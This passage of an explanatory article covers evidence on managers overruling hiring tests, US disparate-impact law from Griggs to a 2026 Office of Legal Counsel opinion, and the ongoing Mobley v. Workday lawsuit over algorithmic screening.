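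The researchers then looked at managers who overruled it. They counted an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the lower colour and not the one with the higher. To allow for differences between groups of applicants, they divided the count by the largest number possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The yellow applicant was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate in the study was 22%.

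Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who stayed for less time, about 6% less for each standard deviation increase in the manager's exception rate, even compared with managers at the same location choosing from similar applicants. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who did so more often should have hired better people. Some applicants whom managers passed over got a job there in a later month, and those with green scores stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The equivalent comparison with yellow applicants gave a difference of only 4%, too imprecise to rule out chance.

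Managers might have been accepting shorter employment to get faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, and found no evidence that exceptions raised it. The lack of job offer records is a more awkward problem, because a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The main result held when they kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes this explanation less likely.

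This is good evidence that the score as a whole predicted something the firms wanted, and that managers often overruled it for bad reasons. But it does not show which questions made the score predictive, or whether each one measured an ability the job needs. A question about hobbies could have added nothing to the predictions, or made them worse, while the test as a whole still predicted well. Hoffman and colleagues also did not examine how the test affected different racial groups or men and women.

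### What US law accepts as proof

US courts began considering this kind of evidence because of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black people, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse requirements that worked as barriers. The ruling established disparate-impact liability under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

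According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a disparate-impact case that reaches trial now has three stages. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

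A predictor that recommended only lacrosse players would accept 40% of men and 10% of women, so a woman challenging it would easily pass the first stage. At the second, the employer would have to show that playing lacrosse is related to the job, or lose. If biased ratings made lacrosse look relevant, she could still propose the programming exercise, which would find more skilled people and favour neither sex.

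Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines treat a selection method that has an adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. An employer whose methods have no adverse impact does not have to conduct a validity study. Employers that conduct one must document it in detail, including any correction for range restriction. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential documentation items for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study.

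The Guidelines let an employer rely on a correlation with important work behaviour. Kim thinks this kind of rule suits traditional tests better than data mining. Courts developed it for tests that claimed to measure workers' abilities, so they asked whether the measurement was valid and relevant to the job. A data-mining model has no theory of behaviour for a court to examine, and Kim objects that it meets a purely statistical standard by definition. She wants courts to ask whether the relationship is causal, and therefore a reliable basis for predicting what people will do.

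A strict requirement that a feature cause good performance would exclude some useful features. In the earlier example, subscribers to the trade magazine were more likely to be skilled, although reading it taught them nothing. A less demanding rule could accept a feature if the employer explained why it is correlated with performance, and showed that the correlation holds within each group and for an outcome that doesn't depend on biased ratings. This rule would accept the magazine subscription and reject lacrosse. It would still be hard to apply in some cases, because employers often have no outcome that is free of someone's judgement.

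Kim also proposes a broader change. She reads Title VII as directly prohibiting classification bias, her term for using classification schemes that worsen inequality or disadvantage along lines such as race or sex. She focuses on the effects of sorting people with a biased model, whether or not anyone at the firm meant to discriminate.

### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional.

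The office argues that if unequal results are enough to make an employer liable, employers will make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself discrimination. The office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

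It would make every stage of a case easier for employers. Applicants would need strong proof that one particular practice caused the disparity. Employers would only need to show that the practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. An applicant who proposed an alternative would have to prove that it worked equally well, and would lose if its cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable.

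Under this reading, common selection methods are presumed to be job-related, including aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements. Only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could make an employer liable. The office also calls the Guidelines' validation requirements unlawful. It says that typical employers can't understand the requirements, and that the cost of studies and lawsuits discourages employers from trying new methods.

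An objection is that Duke Power required a high-school education and a general intelligence test, which are close to two of the methods that the office now presumes to be job-related. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court accepted that there was no discriminatory intent and held that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives.

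Relying on the presumption also means assuming what validation is supposed to find out. That may do little harm for a typing test, whose connection with typing is obvious. For a predictor with thousands of features, plausibility is a very low standard, because people can usually think of an explanation after seeing a correlation. A vendor could say that playing lacrosse shows teamwork, and that might be enough under the office's reading. The opinion doesn't discuss hiring algorithms, so it's uncertain how the presumption would apply to them.

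An opinion from this office guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, which can still hear lawsuits from applicants. State laws such as those in California and Illinois also remain in force. The office acknowledged in the opinion that the Guidelines were still in effect. By October 2026 a proposal to withdraw them had gone to the White House for review, but that does not repeal them. Even if they were withdrawn, Title VII itself would still require job-relatedness.

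### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday may eventually test how these rules apply to a hiring algorithm. He and three other applicants allege that the company's screening tools discriminated against them. In 2025 the court preliminarily allowed Mobley to pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of similar applicants nationwide.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she let the claims under California's employment law continue. At this stage, it was enough that the applicants had alleged Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She also rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of the employers using its software.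 Under California law, a company acting for an employer can be directly liable for its own actions.

The judge also let one applicant, Jill Hughes, add details to a disability claim. Hughes alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, as signs of poor health. If a Workday tool did this, the employer would have to show, as with lacrosse, that the pattern revealed something about the person's ability to do the job. The judge dismissed another applicant's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the applicants had not asked permission to add it. For a similar reason, she removed a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own job applicants.

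The court has not decided in any of these rulings whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. At this stage, a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. The court also has not decided which features the tools used, how those features affected different groups, or whether they were related to the jobs.

Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. The judge ruled against Workday, and she refused on July 6 to let it appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The question could come back after a trial.

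On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge denied the applicants' request for two key categories of evidence. CDF Labor Law (2026) describes the dispute as one over who has to hand over applicant data. Without records of who applied, how the tools scored them and whom employers accepted, the applicants' experts can't calculate selection rates for each group, let alone check whether a feature predicts good work.
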